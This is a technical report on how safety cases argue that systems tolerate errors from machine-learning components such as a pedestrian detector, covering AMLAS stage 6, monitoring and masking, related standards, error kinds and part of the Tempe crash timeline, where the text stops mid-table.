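# Erroneous inputs and outputs of machine learning components in system safety arguments

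## Safety requirements, ML components and safety cases

Machine learning (ML) lets engineers build functions that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as detecting a person in a camera image, but these functions sometimes give wrong answers. When one is used in a car, an aircraft or a hospital system, safety engineers have to work out which wrong outputs it may produce and which bad inputs it may receive, then argue that the rest of the system keeps those errors from hurting anyone. This argument is part of system safety engineering, a discipline older than modern ML and the source of most of the vocabulary below.

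### The running example

An example system is a car with a camera, an ML pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. The camera delivers twenty images ("frames") a second. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of rectangles ("bounding boxes"), one around each person it detects. The brake controller is hand-written software that decides from these boxes whether to brake. The car and its numbers are fictional, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety argument for a very similar system, a pedestrian emergency brake with an ML component.

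The *ML model* is the learned function, here a trained neural network. The *ML component* is the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and cleans up its outputs, and the hardware that runs them. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) treats all of these as a single part when assessing an aircraft braking system, and the same convention suits the car.

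A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. For this car, the harm is a collision, and the hazard is that the car drives on at speed towards someone it could still avoid. *Risk* combines how likely the hazard is with how bad its consequences are. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws these distinctions and another that people outside the field often miss, between what a system is for and what keeps it safe. An automated car has to get into the correct lane before a turn. This is an ordinary system requirement, and a car could meet it and still cause a crash. The matching *safety requirement* in her example is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so forces another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

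In the running example, the safety requirement on the whole car is that it must not hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. Some collisions are unavoidable. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. If the controller and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car slows down at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it travels about 4 metres before braking starts and 13.9²/(2 × 4), or about 24 metres, while braking. It therefore needs about 28 metres to stop. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, no detector will let the car stop in time, and the requirement does not include doing so.

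No single part of the car can meet this requirement alone, so the engineers divide it up. The camera must deliver a usable frame every twentieth of a second. The detector must report anyone on or near the car's path, in the correct position, from 40 metres away. The controller and brakes must respond within their 0.3 seconds. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, counts this allocation of requirements to building blocks as part of a system's architecture. It belongs there because whether the detector is good enough depends on the brakes. The camera takes about seventeen frames between 40 metres and 28 metres, so the detector has about seventeen chances to report a person. If the road allows a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres to stop and the detector has about five.

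A requirement in metres and seconds still has to be translated into a requirement on error rates. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, sketch how to do this for stop signs. They start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car meets in those miles gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the frame rate and the logic of the decision software to derive a figure per frame. They require correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. They do not show the arithmetic that leads to 95%, so the figure is best read as an illustration. They also require that the detector report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1%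 of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes the same two kinds of error in pedestrian detection, where a miss can leave a vehicle failing to brake and a false alarm can make it brake unnecessarily.

The last step is to translate what the component must do into quantities that an ML developer can measure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector that must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing from 50 metres away. In ML terms, this becomes a rule that every bounding box be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. A detector that never outputs a box would satisfy this rule, so Hawkins and colleagues include a separate requirement that the component identify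 the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It is easy to make a small mistake in such a translation, and a small mistake can leave out the case that the original requirement was meant to cover.

### Why the detector errs, and repeats its errors

A reviewer can check the brake controller's code against its written specification, but the detector has no comparable specification. A single high-definition colour frame consists of just over six million numbers, and no one can define what a person looks like in terms of those numbers. Developers collect examples instead, and Paterson and colleagues say that these representative data sets replace the detailed software specification.

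In supervised learning, the usual method, each training example pairs an image with the correct answer. The developers assume that some unknown function g gives the correct answer for every possible image. Training adjusts the model, f, until its answers on the examples are close to the correct ones. The developers hope that f will also agree with g on images outside the training set.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a machine learning component to do and the explicit requirements they use to develop and check it. They point out that leaving requirements implicit in the data is attractive to developers but works badly for rare events. This matters for safety because accidents are rare. For example, a training set may contain thousands of people walking upright but only two lying in the road.

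Some errors are therefore to be expected. Pai attributes them to developers not knowing the form of g and seeing only a limited sample of the inputs. No one can calculate exactly how often f and g will disagree on new images, and theory gives at best a probabilistic bound. A detector may make no mistakes in testing only because the tests did not include the images it gets wrong.

The detector's errors are repeatable, though, because f stays fixed once training stops and always returns the same output for the same input. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a particular frame, it will miss that pedestrian every time it processes that frame, and so will a second copy of the detector. Safety engineers call an error like this *systematic*, as opposed to random. In the ISO 26262 definitions that *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes, a random hardware failure can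 occur unpredictably and follows a probability distribution, whereas a systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. Under these definitions, a worn-out chip is a random failure, while a programming bug and the missed pedestrian are systematic.

It may then seem odd to talk about the detector's error *rate*. Pai's answer is that the randomness comes from the world. Let Pr(x) be the probability that the car meets input x, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the model's answer for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability of an error is then

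$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The error rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model is wrong. Suppose a detector gets everything right except pedestrians under umbrellas at dusk. In a dry city, one frame in 1,000 shows such a person, so the error rate is 0.1%. In a rainy city, one frame in 200 does, so the same model has an error rate of 0.5%. The error rate depends on the environment as well as the model, so a rate measured in one place may not hold in another.

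Khlaaf objects to such numbers. She argues that measuring software safety as though software failed at random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause systematic failures, and she extends this objection to ML. Civil aviation has long taken a similar approach to conventional software. Its guidelines deliberately omit failure probabilities and require a rigorous development process instead. Pai expects regulators to ask for probabilities once ML is involved, and he tries to supply them in his paper.

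Pai's and Khlaaf's positions are closer than they look, because Pai claims only that the model encounters inputs it fails on with some frequency, not that it fails at random. His number is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of Pr(x), so Khlaaf's objection is a serious one where they know little about what the car will encounter. But she also describes the behaviour of ML models as non-deterministic, which is not true of a fixed model like this detector.

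### Fault, error and failure

Engineers disagree on what *failure*, *error* and *fault* mean. The definitions that fit this subject best are in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service that a system delivers stops being correct. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

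Suppose the training images contain hardly any wheelchair users. That gap is a fault, and it lies dormant until a wheelchair user comes into view and the detector outputs no box. The detector has then failed, because it should have output a box. For the car, the missing box is so far only an error in its internal state, because the car has not yet done anything wrong. If later frames produce a box in time, the car brakes and the error never affects its external behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors end this way. If no box comes, the car itself fails. Whether an event counts as a failure or an error therefore depends on which system is being considered, and a component's failure amounts to a fault in the system that contains it.

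ML introduces unfamiliar faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observes that all of these faults appear as an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures appear the same way, so the paper concludes that existing methods for analysing failures still apply.

Other sources define these terms differently. ISO 26262, as quoted in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), defines a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour due to a fault, which poorly describes a detector that runs normally but overlooks someone. Khlaaf follows a software engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the error, often a human mistake, comes before the fault rather than after it, and the fault is the error's manifestation in the software. Readers comparing claims across these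 documents should check the definitions first.

From here on, *fault* means an underlying cause, such as a gap in the training data or a cracked lens. *Error* means either an output of the ML component that departs from what its role in the system requires, or an input that is corrupted, adversarial or outside the conditions for which the developers built and checked the component. *Failure*, unless a component is named, means that the whole system violates a safety requirement.

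### Safety cases and AMLAS

The person who decides whether a car may go on the road did not build it, so engineers write a *safety case* to support the decision. Hawkins and colleagues follow the usual definition, in which a safety case sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose and in particular surroundings.

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. A small GSN diagram might have three boxes. The top box holds a *claim*, called a "goal" in GSN: "The detector reports pedestrians within 40 metres as often as required." A box beside it gives the *context*: "City streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h." The box underneath holds the *evidence*, called a "solution": "Test results on 20,000 labelled frames that the developers did not use in training." A sceptical reader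 can now see what to question, such as whether the car ever drives at dusk or whether all 20,000 frames came from one city in one summer.

Most claims are too broad for a single piece of evidence to support. A *strategy* box describes how such a claim is divided into smaller ones, such as one for each kind of weather, and a *justification* box gives the reason for dividing it this way. Another box lists the *assumptions* that the argument takes for granted.

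Since similar arguments recur from one product to the next, engineers keep patterns with blanks to fill in. The top claim in the pattern that Paterson and colleagues print is that an ML component, whose name is left blank, satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim assumes that the system's safety engineers identified those requirements correctly, which the safety case for the whole car has to justify. If 40 metres was the wrong distance, even a flawless argument about the detector would show only that it meets the wrong requirement.

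That pattern comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli published at the University of York in February 2021. They wrote it mainly for models that, like the pedestrian detector, learn from labelled examples before deployment and not during it. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case, and engineers may go through them several times. In the first stage, they identify which of the system's safety requirements the ML component must meet, and in the second they translate these into requirements on the model. The third stage covers the data and the fourth the training. In the fifth, engineers verify the model against its requirements on data that was not used to develop it. In the sixth, they install the model on its hardware, connect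 it to the camera and the brake controller, and test the whole system. At this stage they must also argue that the car stays safe when the detector is wrong.

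## The argument that the system tolerates the component's errors

The part of stage 6 that deals with the detector's errors is short: one main claim, a justification and two supporting claims.

### The claims in stage 6

The labels in AMLAS follow GSN. "G" marks a claim, "J" marks a justification, and the first digit is the stage number. The top claim, G6.1, is that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the car. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into a claim about integration and a claim about operation.

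The integration claim, G6.2, is that the component meets its requirements when engineers run the whole system through a defined set of scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. They support the claim with test results, often from a simulator, in which case they also have to show that the simulator represents the real car well enough.

The operation claim, G6.3, is that the component continues to meet its requirements in everyday use. Two claims support it. G6.6 is about the design, so engineers can argue for it before the car carries passengers. G6.7 is that the behaviour observed in service continues to satisfy the requirements.

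Claim G6.6 is that the system design around the component is robust, meaning that none of the errors the engineers have predicted will cause a violation of a safety requirement. The claim covers erroneous inputs to the component from the rest of the system, erroneous outputs from the component, and assumptions made during development that may stop being true. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight, in a car that measures the light level and hands control back to a human driver if the level falls too low.

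J6.2 accompanies G6.6 and gives the engineers' reason for believing they have identified enough of the possible errors. Without it, a team that had thought of only one error could satisfy G6.6 by handling that one.

Two claims underneath G6.6 support it:

- G6.8 is that the design includes enough monitoring that any erroneous behaviour that could violate a safety requirement "will be identified if it occurs during operation".
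- G6.9 is that the system can respond acceptably when monitoring reveals erroneous behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues mention redundancy and safe degraded operation as possible responses. For the car, degraded operation might mean driving at walking pace.

Like AMLAS, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gave monitoring a central place. It was published in the same month, written for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, and offered argument templates for a safety monitor architecture. Paterson and colleagues later objected that these templates lacked guidance on connecting the safety case to the process of developing an ML model.

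### The erroneous behaviour log

G6.6 concerns errors that the engineers have identified, and they record these in the erroneous behaviour log, which has the label [DD] in AMLAS.

Engineers start the log before deployment by predicting what kinds of erroneous output the model will produce, in enough detail to choose a response to each. They base these predictions on tests run during model training and on later verification, and integration testing may add more. They also record erroneous inputs. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources of these: noise and uncertainty in other parts of the system, the complexity of the operating environment, and adversaries. Once the system is in use, the log also includes the erroneous outputs and suspicious internal model states that monitoring detects.

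Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe a layout for the log. For the fictional car, it might begin like this:

| Erroneous behaviour | How the engineers found it | How the car detects it | How the car responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: rain on the lens blurs the image | Camera tests | A sharpness check on every frame | It slows down and cleans the lens |
| Output: no box for a pedestrian whom a lamp post briefly hides | Verification tests | The tracking software had a box for this person in earlier frames | It keeps the person's last known position for up to three frames |
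| Output: no box for a wheelchair user | Review of the training images | No method yet | No response yet |
| Assumption: the car drives only in daylight | Development records | A light sensor | It hands control to the driver |

The lamp post entry adapts an example from Hawkins and colleagues. People do not vanish, so the system can safely ignore a brief gap in the detections of someone it has already seen. The wheelchair entry shows that identifying an error is not enough. The engineers know about this error, but the car cannot detect it, so G6.8 is false. Until they retrain the model or add another sensor, they cannot claim G6.6 for this car.

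The log can also miss errors, because engineers use it to decide what to monitor, and monitoring supplies new entries. An error that nobody predicted and no monitor catches will stay out of the log unless someone learns of it another way, such as from a driver's complaint or a crash investigation. A short log may mean that the detector makes few kinds of error, or that the engineers and their monitors have missed some.

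### The premises and their evidence

Stripped of its notation, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Identification (J6.2).** The engineers have identified every erroneous input, erroneous output and failed assumption that could make the car violate a safety requirement.
2. **Monitoring (G6.8).** Whenever one of these occurs, the car detects it in time to act.
3. **Response (G6.9).** Whenever the car detects one, its response keeps it within its safety requirements.
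4. **Conclusion.** No erroneous input, erroneous output or failed assumption makes the car violate a safety requirement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but this version is stricter than the original in two ways. Hawkins and colleagues ask only for "sufficient" identification and monitoring and an "acceptable" response. They also limit G6.6 to predicted errors, whereas the conclusion above covers all errors, because an unpredicted error can also lead to a collision with a pedestrian. The identification premise extends the argument from predicted errors to all errors.

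No real system will satisfy the strict version. Some errors will not be in the log, monitors will miss others, and some responses will fail. Each of these failures can lead to a collision, so their combined rate must stay within the rate of violations the engineers can tolerate.

The words "in time" are also an addition, since G6.8 as published has no deadline. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 12 metres between the detector's 40-metre range and the car's 28-metre stopping distance in less than 0.9 seconds. A monitor that needs a full second to recognise a missed pedestrian could therefore satisfy the published wording but respond too late for the car to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

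Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. For identification, engineers can cite the failures they found in testing, the difficult cases they included in verification and the results of a system safety analysis. It is hard to say whether such evidence could ever show that the list is complete. GSN makes this question easy to overlook, because engineers place evidence under claims, while a justification is only a statement at the side. The diagram would look finished even if a team wrote only "We reviewed every test failure" in the J6.2 box.

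For the monitoring premise, engineers need to know how often the monitor catches each error in the log. They might replay recorded drives in which they know the detector was wrong and count the alarms. They also need to count false alarms, those raised when the detector was right, because these affect the response premise. G6.9 covers only the response to real errors, but the car responds the same way to a false alarm, so the evidence has to show that the response is safe in both situations.

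The argument also has to show that the response works in the conditions that set off the alarm. Handing control to the driver is reasonable at dusk, when the light fades over many minutes, but much less so at the entrance to an unlit tunnel, where the light disappears within a second or two and the driver may be looking elsewhere.

### Errors that the design masks

An example in AMLAS itself shows a gap in the split into monitoring and response. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that has to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame. The system therefore uses the majority result from a series of consecutive frames.

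Suppose the series is five frames long and the detector misses a pedestrian in two of them. The other three outvote these two, and the car brakes. The system raised no alarm about the two bad frames and did not have to establish which frames were wrong. By the wording of G6.8, the car failed to identify two errors, yet it behaved correctly. Avižienis and colleagues call this *masking*, meaning that redundancy in the design hides the error from the rest of the system.

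Monitoring and response together are therefore enough to make an identified error harmless, but they are not the only way. An assessor who applied the pattern literally would have to reject a design that relies on voting instead, even if it were safe. More likely, the engineers would call the vote a form of monitoring and collect evidence of how often it catches errors, when they need evidence of how often errors coincide. If the detector is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is right 94% of the time. If whatever spoils one frame always spoils all five, the figure stays at 80%. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a safety case that assumed independence would need good evidence for it.

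The text around Hawkins and colleagues' pattern requires engineers to design the system to stay acceptably safe despite the predicted erroneous outputs, by whatever means, and a vote can meet this requirement. This is a better basis for including voting than G6.9, which lists redundancy among the responses but applies only "if monitoring reveals erroneous behaviour". A vote runs on every frame, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

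Engineers can repair the argument by replacing the separate monitoring and response premises with the claim that, for each identified error, either the car detects it in time and responds safely, or the design stops it from affecting the car's behavior.

Monitoring is still worthwhile in a design that masks errors because, as Avižienis and colleagues warn, masking can conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy it depends on. If a scratched lens lowered the detector's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the vote would be right only 68% of the time even with independent errors, and the result of the vote would not show the decline. Counting how often frames disagree would give some warning. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, also requires monitoring of the model's outputs and internal states.

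### The 2025 version

Paterson and colleagues, who include all six people who wrote the original guidance, rearranged stage 6 in their 2025 journal article on AMLAS. The label [DD] now refers to a *deployment assumptions log*. Engineers use it to record their assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive, and their strategies for recognising when the component is operating outside its safe scope. Paterson and colleagues do not mention the model's predicted errors when they describe the log's contents.

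The claims have changed as well. Three now support the top claim:

- Differences between the actual hardware or software and what the developers assumed do not compromise the safety requirements (G6.2).
- Integration testing shows that the deployment is good enough (G6.3).
- A process that continues throughout the system's life will deal acceptably with any violated assumptions (G6.4).

Some labels have changed meaning. G6.6 used to be the claim that the design is robust to error, but it is now the claim that the component passes its integration tests. A safety case that cites "AMLAS G6.6" should therefore give the year.

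Paterson and colleagues want online monitoring to compare the component's performance with its safety requirements while the system runs. If the component falls short, they leave recovery to the design of the wider system, which might switch to another component or mode of operation. They place system-level testing and safety assessment outside the scope of AMLAS and refer readers to other guidance.

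This change makes sense because the 2021 pattern required the detector's developers to argue about the design of the whole car in the safety case for one component. They may not control the brakes, the tracking software or any other sensors.

The new version also deals better with the common practice of training a model with one software library and running it in the vehicle with a lighter one. In the stop sign example, the lighter library stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the detector less accurate. Paterson and colleagues require the engineers to repeat the verification on the hardware that will go into the car. Hawkins and colleagues had also told engineers to check the hardware, but the 2025 pattern includes a separate claim for this check.

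Another gain is the attention to what people learn after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis. Its use revealed that it could correctly identify a cancer while marking too little of the affected tissue on its map. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so a log of predicted errors would not have included it, and its discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

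The main loss concerns errors that occur while every assumption holds. For example, the detector might miss a pedestrian in daylight, with a clean lens, in a city that the training data covered well. An assumptions log would not record this miss, because no assumption failed. Monitoring the detector's average performance may not reveal it either, since a detector that is wrong on 5% of frames still meets the requirement in the stop sign example. The 2021 pattern required engineers to explain what the system does about such errors, while the 2025 pattern leaves the explanation to whoever writes the safety case for the whole car.

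J6.2 has no direct successor. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the deployment assumptions log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. Engineers can use the log to show that they have a monitor for each assumption they recorded, but not that they recorded every assumption that matters.

### Where York's system-level guidance takes over

Paterson and colleagues recommend SACE, also from York, among other guidance for the wider system. The current edition is version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026). It keeps the substance of the older AMLAS claim but generalises it to any part of an autonomous system. It leaves the assurance of ML components themselves to AMLAS.

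SACE follows the design from the whole system down to its subsystems. At each level, engineers claim that "potential hazardous failures" are "acceptably managed". To support this claim, they identify the failures that could occur at that level and define mitigations for them. "Mitigation" covers masking as well as detection and response, so SACE does not have the gap in the 2021 pattern.

A separate claim is that the system remains safe enough outside its operating context (the conditions in which it is supposed to drive itself). The engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely in both directions and has a strategy for minimising risk outside them. The daylight example would belong here, although the 2021 version of AMLAS put it under the same claim as an ordinary missed pedestrian. The two call for different evidence, because a light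 sensor can detect nightfall but no comparably simple sensor can detect that the pedestrian detector has just missed someone.

SACE is also stricter about identification. In their version of GSN, Hawkins and colleagues use a black square, called an *assurance claim point*, to mark elements for which engineers must supply a further argument for confidence. One is attached to the list of hazardous scenarios, and SACE provides an argument pattern for showing that the list is complete and correct. The same treatment would suit J6.2.

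The SACE argument works only if the engineers analysing the whole car know how the detector fails. The ML developers could have used the erroneous behaviour log to tell them. The 2025 version of stage 6 includes no document for this purpose, so a project that combines the 2025 article with SACE would benefit from keeping the old log under some other name.

### Parallel demands in other guidance

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, takes a different approach. SCSC (2022), in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (document SCSC-153B), lists outcomes that engineers should achieve and lets them construct the argument as they like. Five of the objectives concern tolerance:

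- ARC1-1: failures of the subsystems that supply the inputs
- ARC1-2: operational inputs inconsistent with the training inputs
- ARC1-3: faults and failures inside the computation
- ARC1-4: adversarial attempts to disrupt it
- ARC1-5: incorrect outputs

In each case, the objective is that the system tolerates the problem, so masking is allowed. One of SCSC's suggested designs for ARC1-5 combines the outputs of several models by voting. The others use a conventionally programmed checker that can trigger a second attempt, or a switch that falls back on simpler conventional software. SCSC includes ARC1-5 on the grounds that even the best ML component probably has an error density orders of magnitude greater than that of traditional safety-critical software.

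The objectives separate kinds of erroneous input that AMLAS puts in one list, and ARC1-2 is the one most specific to ML. Under ARC1-2, an input counts as inconsistent if the training, test and verification data do not support it. ARC1-2 does not cover changes in how often familiar inputs occur. For example, if developers add pictures to the training set until wheelchair users appear in a tenth of its images, wheelchair users will be far rarer on the street than in the training set, but they will still be a familiar kind of input.

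SCSC divides the work for ARC1-2 into detection and response, much as AMLAS does. The simplest check it describes stores the smallest and largest value of each input feature in the data and rejects anything outside those limits. This is easy to build but crude, because the data may contain no examples from large regions within the limits. After detecting an inconsistent input, the system might replace it with a similar input that the data supports, or declare the output invalid and rely on the measures for ARC1-5.

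SCSC also compared its objectives with AMLAS and found that they covered the same topics, but it matched only the headline objectives of each AMLAS stage and did not examine the argument patterns in detail. For the stage 6 integration objective, it cites ARC1-1 and ARC1-5 as examples but not ARC1-2, although AMLAS explicitly requires engineers to consider erroneous inputs from a complex environment. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives have more support in theory than in practice. A later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same stated aim and scope.

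For cars, Paterson and colleagues name ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", as a standard to use alongside AMLAS. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 has two central concepts. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the specification or performance of a function, such as the detector's poor recognition of people under umbrellas at dusk. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour, in this case someone crossing the road at dusk under an umbrella.

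The triggering condition is information that an entry in the erroneous behaviour log may lack. "The detector sometimes misses pedestrians" is a correct entry but of little use to engineers. Once they know the triggering condition, they can stage it on a test track, collect more images of it, or restrict the car to daylight. ISO 21448 also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and requires work to reduce both. The identification premise in AMLAS is in effect a claim that few important scenarios remain unknown.

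ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, builds on both car standards and applies them to AI. Its scope includes the insufficient outputs of AI elements as well as their systematic errors and random hardware errors, so one safety argument can cover a missed pedestrian, a bug in the image-processing code and a failing chip. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS supported the development of ISO/PAS 8800.

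Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes a version of the same demand law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this. It also requires measures against attacks such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Unlike AMLAS, the article does not require a structured argument, and it sets no threshold for judging whether a design is "as resilient as possible".

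The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 would still not apply directly to the fictional car, because the Act leaves requirements for type-approved road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle legislation.

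## What makes an output erroneous

"No box for a wheelchair user" belongs in the erroneous behaviour log only if the detector should have output a box. The detector has no full specification, so engineers have to choose what to compare its outputs with: the labels in the test data, the true state of the world, or what the rest of the car needs from the detector. These standards usually give the same result, but some of the cases where they differ matter for safety.

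### Labels, the world and the detector's role

A label is the answer a person attached to a test image. Comparing outputs with labels is easy to automate, but it requires a rule for how closely an output box must match the labelled box. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

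Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, count a person as detected if the detector outputs a box with an IoU and a confidence score that are both at least 0.5. On a standard set of test photographs, the detector YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. The other 35.7% can include people with no box, a badly placed box, or a box with too low a score.

A badly placed box may be harmless. Suppose a pedestrian's label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 15 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,500, so the IoU is 0.45 and the test counts the pedestrian as missed. If she is 1.7 metres tall, the box is off by only about 25 centimetres, and the car would still brake for her.

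A box that passes the test but leads to a collision is more worrying. Suppose the brake controller calculates a pedestrian's distance from the lower edge of the box, which it assumes is where her feet touch the road. The camera is 1.5 metres above the road, she is 28 metres away, and the box ends 45 centimetres above her feet. A line from the camera through that edge meets the road 28 × 1.5/(1.5 − 0.45) = 40 metres ahead, so the controller calculates that she is 40 metres away. The box still covers 1.25 metres of her 1.7-metre height, so its IoU is about 0.74 and it passes the test. If the detector keeps making this error, a controller that brakes only when it calculates a distance of 28 metres will start braking at 19.6 metres and hit her at about 30 km/h. The AMLAS rule that a box be at most 10% larger than necessary would not catch this error either, because the box is too small.

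Paterson and colleagues face the same problem with stop signs. Their detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, but its test scores measure overlap. They ask developers to calculate distances from the video and show that any box that fails the ML requirement on overlap also violates the distance requirement. Safety depends on the converse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also fails the overlap requirement. The pedestrian's box shows that this may not hold.

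Labels can also be wrong. If a labeller overlooks someone in a dark doorway and the detector finds her, the test counts the correct detection as an error. In other tasks, even experts disagree about the right answer. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the Paige Prostate Suite, a tool that helps pathologists read images of biopsy slides. One of the tool's outputs is a Gleason score, which grades a cancer by the pattern of its glands. Pathologists often disagree about this score, and the tool was trained on their opinions. On one slide, the tool gave a score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7. Jia and colleagues call such a score "discrepant" rather than wrong, since more than one score may be reasonable.

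This report follows the third standard and defines an erroneous output as one that departs from what the component's role in the system requires. Under this definition, the box that is 25 centimetres off is acceptable, and the one that ends above the pedestrian's feet is erroneous. The disadvantage is that engineers have to work out what the rest of the system needs, and the answer changes when the system does. They also still need labels to measure performance, so they have to show that their scoring rule catches the errors that matter for the car.

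Safety requirements can define an erroneous output without specifying what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Each requirement on the ML component includes a measurable quantity, a limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, and a tolerable probability of failure. For a car travelling at 31 metres per second, the error in its estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, so a single bad frame does not violate the requirement. A similar requirement for a pedestrian detector might be that, in daylight, it locates anyone on or near the car's path to within 1 metre of their true position, with no gap longer than three frames.

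### Seven kinds of error

To cover every kind of error, suppose the detector also labels cyclists and vehicles and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1.

| Error | Example | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No box for a pedestrian in the car's lane | The car does not brake |
| Invented | A box around a person on an advertising poster | The car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it |
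| Misclassified | A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist | The car predicts the wrong path for her |
| Misplaced | A box that ends above the pedestrian's feet | The car brakes too late |
| Late | A correct box that arrives half a second late | The car travels 7 metres further before it responds |
| Unstable | A box or label that changes from frame to frame | The car cannot tell where the pedestrian is going |
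| Wrongly confident | A score of 0.95 for a shadow | The car trusts the detector over a radar that is right |

The same kind of error can be more or less dangerous depending on its details. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false lane marking that appears closer than the real one more dangerous than one that appears further away. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that correctly recognises a road sign but puts it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, a car that obeys it may stop on the main carriageway.

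The hazard also depends on who or what uses the output. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of a late output from the prostate tool as negligible, because pathologists can read the slides without it. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no equivalent fallback when an output is late.

Confidence scores are little help with missed pedestrians because a detector scores only the boxes it outputs. Zimmermann and colleagues use the term *silent failure* for cases where a detector confidently returns nothing although someone is there. Sometimes the model produces a box for the missed person but gives it a low score, such as 0.3. Software that discards every box below 0.5 then also discards the only sign of that person.

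### Errors over time: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the system had classified her and where it had expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
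|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

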